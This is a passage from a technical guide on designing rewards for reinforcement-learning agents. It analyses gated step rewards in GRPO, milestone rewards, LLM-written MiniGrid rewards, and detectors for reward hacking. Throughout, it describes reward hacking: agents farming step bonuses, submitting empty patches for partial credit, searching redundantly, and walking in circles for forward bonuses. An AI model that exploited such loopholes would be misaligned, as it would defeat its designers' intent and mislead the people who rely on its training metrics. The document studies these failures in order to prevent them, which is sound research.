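| No gate, 25 steps | 19.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| No gate, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gate, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 42.0 |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 |

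The gate prevented the collapse, but it didn't produce agents that could fix bugs. The share of solved tasks stayed at 0.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and zero on kBench.

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the extra submissions were empty. After 75 training steps with the gate, the agent submitted without changing anything in 71.4 percent of attempts, up from 28.0 percent before reinforcement learning. An empty submission earns no step rewards, but it takes only one command and raises the completion reward from −2 to −1. The lower levels of the completion reward therefore act as intermediate rewards, though the agent can't collect them repeatedly.

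Results at different thresholds support the same conclusion. With a threshold of −2, the gate never closes, and both rates fell to zero after 75 steps. With a threshold of 10, only solved tasks earn step rewards, so this model almost never received them. Both rates still improved, though more slowly than with a threshold of −1, which requires only a submission. The four-level completion reward was evidently enough for the model to improve, and the step rewards sped this up.

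A threshold of 0 also lets agents farm rewards. An agent can spend 13 turns searching, change one line and submit, which earns 6.0 whether or not the change makes sense. On SWE-bench Verified, agents changed the code in fewer than a quarter of attempts, so few attempts can have used this strategy. A model that edits files more readily might learn it.

### Why a small bonus can have a large effect

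Shrinking the step rewards looks like a simpler solution. If 15 turns of searching earned 0.04 in total, no agent should give up a completion reward of 1 for it. That reasoning holds for the return, but GRPO learns only from how the returns differ within a group of attempts. If attempt i has a return of r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, but it also enlarges tiny differences in reward.

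Suppose four attempts all fail and earn bonuses of 0, 0, 0 and 0.04. The average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0173, so the last attempt's advantage is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.0173, or about 1.73. Multiplying the bonuses by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 100, so the advantage stays the same. The table compares this group with others, using a completion reward of 1 and a gate that allows the bonus only when an attempt succeeds.

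| Returns in the group | Advantages without the gate | Advantages with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.04 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 (all fail) | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (one succeeds) | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0.04 | 1.73, −0.61, −0.61, −0.51 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1.04 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

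Without the gate, a bonus of 0.04 in a failed group has as much influence as a success in another group. The advantage of a single bonus is √(G − 1) for G attempts, or about 2.6 for eight, so larger groups make this worse. But if one attempt in the group succeeds, the bonus hardly matters. A cap that looks safe therefore works on tasks the agent sometimes solves but not on those it always fails, where the incentive to farm is strongest.

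The gate removes the signal from failed groups, but every attempt in the last row's group succeeds, so the bonus alone determines which attempt training favours. If the bonus grows with the number of steps, the agent will learn to take unnecessary steps on tasks it can already solve. To prevent this, the designer needs either a cap on the bonus that every competent attempt reaches or step rewards that sum to zero over a loop.

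Another option is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of four, the bonus of 0.04 would then have an advantage of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a single success. This restores the effect of a small cap, but GRPO no longer adjusts for differences in reward scale between tasks.

Subtracting the average also weakens penalties, increasingly so as agents farm more and submit less. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, if no attempt in a group submits, all of them receive the same −2, and subtracting the average cancels it. If groups have eight attempts and all tasks are equally hard, this would happen in fewer than 1 percent of groups at the initial submission rate of 47.6 percent. After 75 steps, the ungated agents' submission rate had fallen to 9 percent, and it would happen in almost half of all groups. At their final rate of 1.4 percent, it would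 happen in about nine out of ten.

### Searching too much and searching too little

A gate can also regulate how often an agent looks things up. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better. Before deciding, the model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or the medical literature. The reward is

J + λ·S if J > 0, and 0 otherwise,

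where J is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, S rewards choosing a suitable search tool, and λ is 0.5.

Hu and colleagues compared this with variants that each changed one part of the reward. When the tool reward no longer depended on a correct judgment, the model searched excessively in training and testing. When they removed the tool reward, the model stopped using the tools and judged from memory, and its performance dropped noticeably. They show these two results as training curves, without final accuracies.

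The paper's only figures for this comparison concern the size of the gated tool reward. Doubling λ to 1 gave an average accuracy of 89.60 percent, against 86.90 percent for the standard version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The main results list 91.33 percent for the standard version, so the 86.90 percent figure must come from another run or a different way of measuring.

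The excessive searching shows that a modest limit on the tool reward wasn't enough. According to the paper, the total reward without the gate could not exceed 1.5, so the tool reward was worth at most half as much as a correct judgment. GRPO's rescaling could explain why the tool reward had so much influence. Training used groups of five attempts, so if all five judgments were wrong and only one attempt earned the tool reward, that attempt would have an advantage of 2.

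This task suits a gate because the judge has only two options, so even a model that guesses is right half the time and the gate opens often from the start of training. But a model that searches with the right tool, ignores the results and guesses would still average 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing without a search. Without the gate, it would average 1.0. The gate therefore halves the reward for unused searches instead of removing it.

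Rewarding only the final answer can also lead to too much searching. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which also describes the form-filling agent, reports that a question-answering agent trained this way issued many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. This is compatible with the earlier result. Searching carries almost no penalty under such a reward, so an agent that sometimes benefits from another search has little reason to stop, but one that can often answer from memory still has little reason to search.

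### When the gate never opens

With a strict gate, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. This happens in about 43 percent of groups of eight when one attempt in ten succeeds, and in 98 percent when one in 500 succeeds, as with the bug-fixing model.

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent gets little credit for partial success. Their agents write programs that train a machine-learning model on a dataset, and can run and revise each program over up to 20 turns. Running such programs on full-sized data is slow, so Zhou and colleagues generated 848 artificial training tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. This cut the average running time from 196 seconds to 14.

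Each task has score thresholds named after the medals in online data-science competitions. The reward adds up as follows:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Steps in the required format | Up to 0.1, by share of steps |
| Valid set of predictions | 0.3 |
| Better than the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Silver threshold | 0.2 |
| Gold threshold | 0.1 |

Every part of the reward except the format reward depends on the final result, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a step. The format reward is based on a share instead of a count, so it can't exceed 0.1 however many steps the agent takes. The overall reward gives credit for partial success without a gate or an incentive to loop.

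Zhou and colleagues compared it with a sparse reward of up to 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold. They tested the agents on 22 real competition tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent won any medal, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Sparse reward | Reward for each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6 (3) | 13.6 (3) | 22.7 (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2 (4) | 18.2 (4) | 22.7 (5) |
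| Qwen3-30B | 13.6 (3) | 13.6 (3) | 27.3 (6) |

Training with the sparse reward brought no additional medals at any size. With a reward for each threshold, the 30-billion-parameter model won medals on six tasks, up from three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also produced valid predictions on every task, compared with 86.4 percent of tasks under the sparse reward. However, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the median more often with the sparse reward (31.8 percent against 27.3 percent).

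The sparse reward may have failed for more than one reason. It still rewarded correct formatting, and Zhou and colleagues used GRPO with groups of four. If no attempt in a group reached gold, rewards differed only because of formatting, and GRPO would have rescaled those differences to full strength. Most of the training signal could therefore have been about formatting. A gate that also withheld the format reward would have avoided this, but then the agent would have learned nothing from those groups.

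### Opening the gate gradually

A soft gate gives a larger share of the intermediate rewards as the result improves, so attempts that nearly succeed still receive some reward. Verma used one to repair the question-answering agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for information before answering.

The original reward added five terms. One was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer. The others rewarded the agent for basing its answer on the text it had found and penalised search costs, repeated searches and invalid commands. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers in testing had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The agent was earning credit for well-supported but wrong answers. It wasn't farming by repetition, since it was making only about one search per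 question at the time.

The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the agent's responses were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The repaired reward was

F1 + F1·σ(F1)·A, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and A is the sum of the four other terms. The factor in front of A is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a correct answer.

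A smooth gate is useful in GRPO because it distinguishes between imperfect answers, so the agent can still learn from a group with no correct answers. Verma argues that a smooth gate is better than a strict one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need this because it never differentiates the reward.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, a partly correct answer can earn more than a correct one. If the other terms add up to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.7 earns 1.17, while a correct answer whose other terms add up to 0 earns 1. The weights have to be small enough to prevent this. Second, the gate shrinks penalties, so a completely wrong answer receives no penalty, however many searches the agent wasted on it. A correct answer earns less than a completely wrong one if its penalties add up to more than about 1.37.

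According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward from rising in ways that reduced accuracy, and a version without it did worse. But how much the gate helped is unclear, because two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma hasn't established which is right. Verma's guide also describes the successful gate as soft in one chapter and hard in another.

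For agents that rarely succeed, Verma recommends making only some of the rewards depend on completing the task. Rewards for valid commands and penalties for unsafe actions or loops apply to every attempt, so repetition is penalized even when the attempt fails. Progress earns a reward only if a program confirms it, for example by checking that a form field contains the right value rather than that the agent clicked on it. The agent still receives efficiency rewards only if it completes the task.

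An agent could still farm rewards for confirmed progress by clearing a field and filling it in again. Rewarding the change in the number of correct fields, as SWE-MILE does with tests, would give this loop no net reward. Verma also suggests training the agent on examples first or starting with easier tasks, so that it completes tasks often enough to receive the intermediate rewards.

### Different credit for success and failure

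Another approach gives failed attempts more guidance than successful ones. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, which does this for agents that operate Android phones by tapping and swiping. When an agent completes a task, a language model turns the attempt into a list of milestones, such as pressing the search button. If a later attempt takes a better route, the model revises the list.

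A program compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough in meaning, the agent earns their similarity score, s, as a reward, and the program moves on to the following milestone. The agent can earn each milestone's reward only once and must reach the milestones in order.

What the agent earns besides this depends on the outcome. Suppose it reaches k of K milestones.

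| Step | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a milestone | s | k/K + ζ·s |
| Any other step | 0 | k/K |

ζ is a fixed weight. The program multiplies these amounts by a factor that shrinks during training and adds the results to the completion reward, which is 1 or 0 for the whole attempt. A successful attempt already has the completion reward, so its milestones only need to mark the steps that mattered. In a failed attempt, k/K shows how far the agent got.

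Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, which they had not used for training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Completion only | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
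| Scores for each step | 27.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, training the larger model on completion alone reduced its success rate from 14.3 to 9.5 percent, while training with ADMIRE raised it to 19.0 percent. These percentages fit 3, 2 and 4 solved tasks out of 21, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Removing k/K from failed attempts lowered performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tested. Adding it to successful attempts also made the agents worse, which supports treating failed and successful attempts differently.

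The k/K term, however, applies to every step, even useless ones. If an attempt reaches four of five milestones in ten steps and then swipes back and forth for another twenty, all thirty steps receive at least 0.8 before weighting. ADMIRE's version of GRPO compares single steps across all the attempts in a group, so if the other attempts fail earlier, training makes the swiping more likely too. A completion gate would give the swipes no reward. Crediting only the steps up to the last milestone would still guide the agent toward the milestones without reinforcing the swiping.

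ADMIRE also gives no partial credit on a task until the agent has completed it once, because its milestones come from completed attempts. Designers can instead supply milestones from another source. On AndroidWorld, the smaller model reached 28.4 percent with milestones written by people and 27.6 percent with milestones from the larger model's training, compared with 26.7 percent with completion rewards alone.

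### Guidance outside the reward

A designer can also give the agent detailed guidance without making it a reward. One way is on-policy distillation, which Verma recommends for tasks that a small model almost never completes, such as large software repairs. The agent writes its own attempt, and at each token, training moves its probabilities for the next token closer to those of a stronger teacher model. This works on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

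The comparison enters training as a loss, a measure of error that the algorithm reduces directly. In the version Verma describes, the loss changes what the agent is likely to write at each point but doesn't credit earlier actions for leading there. Running grep a tenth time therefore earns no extra reward from the comparison. If the teacher would have stopped searching by then, training makes the tenth search less likely.

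If the teacher makes mistakes or repeats itself, the agent learns to do the same. The two models also have to divide text into tokens in the same way, and the program has to leave out text that the agent didn't write, such as the output of its commands. Verma therefore advises checking the teacher before training begins.

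## Comparing reward with success and splitting the return by source: generated rewards in MiniGrid

A language model can also write the code that calculates an agent's reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of the task and wrote a Python function that added intermediate rewards to the completion reward. An agent then trained with PPO on the combined reward.

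One of these functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high reward, but it completed the task in only about 5 percent of episodes. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

### What the circles were worth

According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation, an agent that reaches the goal after t steps earns 1 − 0.9·t/T, where T is the step limit, and an agent that fails earns 0. *StructRL* (2026) uses the 6-by-6 version of the task and gives a limit of 360 steps, or ten per cell. At the same rate, the 8-by-8 grid would have a limit of 640 steps, and an 18-step solution would earn 0.9747.

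If the agent moved forward on every step, the bonus would add up to 0.02 × 640 = 12.8, about 13 times the largest possible completion reward. Walking in circles earns less because each turn takes a step and earns nothing. A lap around the edge of a 3-by-3 block takes eight forward steps and four turns. An agent that repeats this lap for a whole episode takes 427 forward steps and earns 8.54.

Each step of delay reduces the completion reward by only 0.0014, while circling earns an average of 0.0133 per step. Without discounting, the agent therefore gets the highest return by circling for as long as it can and finishing at the last moment, when the completion reward has fallen to 0.1.

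Discounting narrows the gap. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, endless circling is worth 1.34, while an 18-step route with ten forward steps is worth about 1.01, including its forward bonuses. Cutting the bonus from 0.02 to below about 0.014 would make the direct route better. But the agent would still have to find that route, and agents without intermediate rewards completed only 2.3 percent of episodes at the end of training.

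### Splitting the return

Return decomposition shows where the reward comes from. If r_{i,t} is the reward from term i at step t, that term contributes

G_i = Σ_t γ^t·r_{i,t},

and the return is the sum of all the G_i. The training program only has to record each term before adding them up.

Wang and colleagues don't report how much the circling agent earned, so the table uses assumed numbers. That agent circles a 3-by-3 block and succeeds in 5 percent of episodes, each time at step 320. The other two agents always succeed. One takes the 18-step route, and the other circles until the last moment, then takes the same route. The amounts are undiscounted averages per episode.

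| Agent | Success rate | Forward bonus | Completion reward | Total return | Share from forward bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, rarely finishes | 5% | 8.33 | 0.03 | 8.35 | 99.7% |
| Circles, then finishes at step 640 | 100% | 8.50 | 0.10 | 8.60 | 98.8% |
| Goes straight to the goal | 100% | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 17.0% |

Ranking the agents by total return puts the best one last. The success rate identifies the agent that rarely finishes, but not the one that wastes 622 steps before finishing. The share of the return that comes from the forward bonus identifies both. Visitation concentration would also show the circling, but not which reward was causing it.

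A large share of the return from one repeatable term can be a sign of farming but doesn't prove it. In a maze where the shortest route needs 100 forward steps, the same bonus would give an efficient agent 2 points, about twice the completion reward. If the task is to make a robot run, nearly all the return should come from forward movement. Shares can also mislead when some terms are penalties. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 9, the bonus makes up 1,000 percent of the return, so it is better to record the amounts as well as the shares.

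The timing of rewards can help settle doubtful cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a way to divide the expected return by reward term and by future step. An agent walking a long route would stop earning the forward bonus when it reached the goal, while a circling agent would keep earning it until time ran out.

*Eureka* (2023), an earlier system in which a language model writes rewards, also breaks the reward down by term. It gives the model each term's minimum, mean and maximum values during training, along with success rates and episode lengths, and instructs it to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. Rescaling would work here if the model reduced the forward bonus enough, but unlike a potential-based reward, it doesn't make the loop worthless.

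### What the agent expects from each term

Return decomposition measures what the agent has earned. Value decomposition estimates how much it can expect to earn from each term in future. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks with a separate output for each term. If the reward is a weighted sum of m terms, the value of taking action a in state s is

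Q(s, a) = w₁·Q₁(s, a) + … + w_m·Q_m(s, a),

where Q_i is the expected discounted return from term i and w_i is its weight. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The program adds the outputs together and uses the total to improve the policy as usual.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers use such values to explain an agent's choice between two actions, by showing how much each term gains or loses. MacGlashan and colleagues used these values to find faults in training. They also introduced a measure of a term's influence, which is how much the next adjustment to the agent's action would change without that term. A term can have a high value but little influence. For example, if a robot earns a point per step for staying upright and none of the actions it is considering would make it fall, the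 term adds the same amount to every action's value and doesn't affect the choice.

In one experiment, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent stood still, expecting almost no forward reward. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over a million training updates. Agents trained this way made more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than those trained with a constant penalty. Standing still only avoided a penalty, so it wasn't farming, but a success rate alone would not have revealed why the robot did it.

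In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the intermediate rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues think this may mean the agent relied on them too much. The separate value estimates also showed that the agent lacked information, because its observations stay the same during the many steps between touchdown and the landing reward. Adding the time since the spacecraft stopped to the agent's input reduced the typical error in predicting the landing reward from 5.61 to 1.05.

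These predictions slow down training. On the walking task, the original algorithm made 174 updates per second, the version with value decomposition made 142, and a version that also resolved conflicts between the terms made 26. The slowest version matched or exceeded the original algorithm's performance overall, while the version with value decomposition alone did much worse on one of eight tasks.

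None of these experiments involved farming, where the method would be limited because its values describe what will happen under the current policy. If an agent always returns to circling, its completion value will be near zero for every action, including a step towards the key. These values predict that the agent won't finish, but they don't show how much it could earn by finishing. Measuring influence also requires a value for each action, which PPO doesn't normally learn, whereas return decomposition works with any training algorithm.

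### An alert and a repair loop

Wang and colleagues automated a simpler check. After the language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes in a trial run called a probe. The program reports possible reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend, if

mean reward > 0.5 and success rate < 0.2.

This rule is a rough form of return decomposition. The completion reward is at most 1, so at a success rate below 20 percent it adds less than 0.2 to the mean. If the mean exceeds 0.5, more than 60 percent of it must come from intermediate rewards.

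However, the rule doesn't show which term is responsible or whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. With the forward bonus, 25 forward moves are enough to reach 0.5. An untrained agent that chooses among MiniGrid's seven actions at random moves forward about 91 times in 640 steps, which could earn 1.8. The alert could therefore detect the faulty reward before an agent had learned to circle. But it would also go off if an agent regularly earned a one-time reward of 0.6 for finding the key and hadn't yet learned to reach the goal.

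A different alert goes off when the mean reward and success rate are both below 0.1, which suggests that the intermediate rewards are too weak. A third detects stalled learning but requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it can't go off during a 500-episode probe.

If the agent succeeds in less than 95 percent of episodes, the language model revises the reward function. The prompt contains the model's previous code, the success rate, the mean reward, any alerts, and general warnings about common mistakes, such as rewarding every step. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

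In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 600 steps would earn 6 points. Success in the first probe was 29 percent. The language model then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67 percent. Larger bonuses for the key, the door and exploration raised it to 78 percent. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps. Success reached 99 percent in full training.

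No alert could have gone off in this run under the stated thresholds, because the success rate was already above 20 percent in the first probe. The general warnings to the model against adding per-step bonuses more likely prompted the first repair.

### Success with and without refinement

The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. In KeyCorridor, the agent must find a key and pick up an object in a locked room. UnlockPickup also has a locked door and an object to pick up. In LavaGap the agent must avoid lava, and in FourRooms it must find a goal.

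| Task | Completion reward only | One attempt by the language model | With refinement | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Refinement helped most on tasks that had clear stages and that agents rarely completed without intermediate rewards. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better with the completion reward alone.

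Refinement used up to 4,500 training episodes, counting the probes, compared with 3,000 for the other methods. The extra training doesn't explain the gains. With 4,500 episodes, agents trained on the completion reward alone reached 4.7 percent on DoorKey-8×8, and those trained on the language model's first attempt reached 57.9 percent.

Success with a single attempt averaged 58.3 percent but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They estimate that the choice of function accounted for 96 percent of the variation in success on DoorKey-8×8, with a confidence interval of 66 to 100 percent. A run could therefore fail because of a bad function and succeed with a different one. Testing three functions and keeping the best raised average success to 92.3 percent on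 DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1 percent on KeyCorridor. The differences from refinement were not statistically significant.

### How much the alerts contributed

Refinement gives the language model several kinds of help at once. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues varied what the model received when revising a function.

| Information for each revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
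| Success rate and mean reward only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| The same numbers and general warnings | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| The same numbers, general warnings and alerts | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The general warnings recovered about two thirds of the difference on DoorKey-8×8 and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor. The further gain from alerts was not statistically significant on either task. On DoorKey-8×8, it came almost entirely from one of the ten runs, which reached 1 percent without alerts and 100 with them. The other nine averaged 97.2 percent without alerts and 97.3 with them. An alert may have helped fix a bad reward in that one run, but the difference could also be due to chance.

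In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the language model the general warnings and a full description of the environment from the start. Both runs in a pair began with the same reward function, which was refined in only one of them. They ran ten pairs for each of three language models on both tasks.

| Language model | Task | First function | After refinement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
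| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 |

None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the experiment was too small to rule out useful gains. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, four pairs improved and six tied. The test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four non-zero differences, so this result could not have reached significance.

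Haiku also did no worse without alerts when given the same number of calls and training episodes. In that version, it wrote two functions and revised them using only the success rate and mean reward. This version reached 98.4 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 percent for refinement with alerts. These differences were not significant either.

### Removing the detector

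Wang and colleagues also ran the system with only the reward-hacking alert removed. In sets of three runs, success rose from 71 to 100 percent on KeyCorridor and from 93 to 95 percent on DoorKey-8×8. They conclude that the alert produced false positives on KeyCorridor and prompted the language model to change rewards that were working. An agent that had learned to find the key but not the object would fit this explanation.

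Other results from the same test make that conclusion uncertain. KeyCorridor also rose to 100 percent without the alert for weak rewards, but fell from 71 to 18 percent without the alert for stalled learning. The alert for stalled learning could not have gone off, so the fall must have come from differences between runs. With the standard settings, different sets of KeyCorridor runs averaged from 35 to 87 percent. A change from 71 to 100 percent in three runs is therefore weak evidence about the detector, although it gives no reason to trust the detector.

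### Thresholds and probe length

Changing the thresholds for the alerts produced similarly irregular results. The table shows success rates from up to five runs per setting.

| Threshold and values tested | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward above 0.3 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 80.0 / 94.2 / 98.6 | 74.0 / 53.2 / 48.2 |
| Success rate below 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 89.8 / 94.8 / 85.8 | 47.0 / 35.4 / 32.2 |
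| Improvement below 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 (inactive alert) | 80.4 / 94.2 / 66.3 | 100.0 / 53.2 / 68.8 |

A higher reward threshold makes the reward-hacking alert go off less often. Average success on KeyCorridor fell with the higher threshold, which suggests that false positives weren't the main problem there. Changing the threshold for the inactive alert moved the KeyCorridor average by as much as 47 points, more than changing either threshold for reward hacking. So these results aren't enough to identify the best threshold for either task.

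The reward threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but could push the mean from 0.1 to 1 and trigger the alert. A threshold on the share of the return that comes from intermediate rewards would avoid this, as long as the terms are all positive.

A longer probe gives the agent more time to show whether a reward works. On DoorKey-8×8, average success after full training was 67 percent with a 300-episode probe, 100 percent with 500 episodes and 98 percent with 800. On KeyCorridor, the averages for the same probe lengths were 49, 40 and 100 percent. Each average comes from only three runs, and one of the DoorKey-8×8 runs with the 300-episode probe ended with no successes.

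Early in training, an agent that is learning slowly and one that has settled into a loop can have the same low success rate. Longer probes help to distinguish them. They also reduce random error in the measured success rate, but this is a smaller problem, since an agent with a 20 percent chance of success already has a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points over 500 episodes. However, three probes of 800 episodes take 2,400 episodes instead of 1,500, and a farming agent spends the extra 900 practising its loop.

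### When the program can't measure success

The rule failed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots rewarded for moving forward. These tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode. On HalfCheetah, the mean reward was around 2,000. The alert went off after every probe, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

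The alert was wrong, but its effect on performance is less clear. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,040 with refinement and 2,190 after one attempt, a small difference given how much the runs varied. On Hopper, it was 525 with refinement and 485 after one attempt. It was 882 when agents trained on Hopper's original reward for as many episodes as refinement used in total, so longer training helped more there than a new reward.

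Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule for these robots with one that compares the return in the two halves of the probe and flags a fall of more than 10 percent or a change of less than 5 percent. The new rule removed the false alerts but brought no reliable improvement. It would also miss a farming agent whose return was still rising because, unlike the old rule, it doesn't compare the return with anything outside the reward.

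Comparing reward with success requires a separate measure of what the designer wants, such as net clockwise progress in the boat race. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) defined such measures for 15 environments and built six detectors, one of which tracks the ratio of the visible reward to the true objective. On episodes labelled by experts, the combined detectors found 81.7 percent of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alerts were correct. Shihab et al. chose the detection thresholds using the same episodes, so these figures may be too optimistic for new environments.

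The share of correct alerts also depends on how common reward hacking is. If 20 percent of the labelled episodes involved reward hacking, the reported figures would mean that the system wrongly flagged about 5.6 percent of normal episodes. With the same error rates, only about 23 percent of alerts would be correct in a new project where 2 percent of episodes involved reward hacking. A program that rewrote the reward after every alert would then usually do so because of a normal episode.
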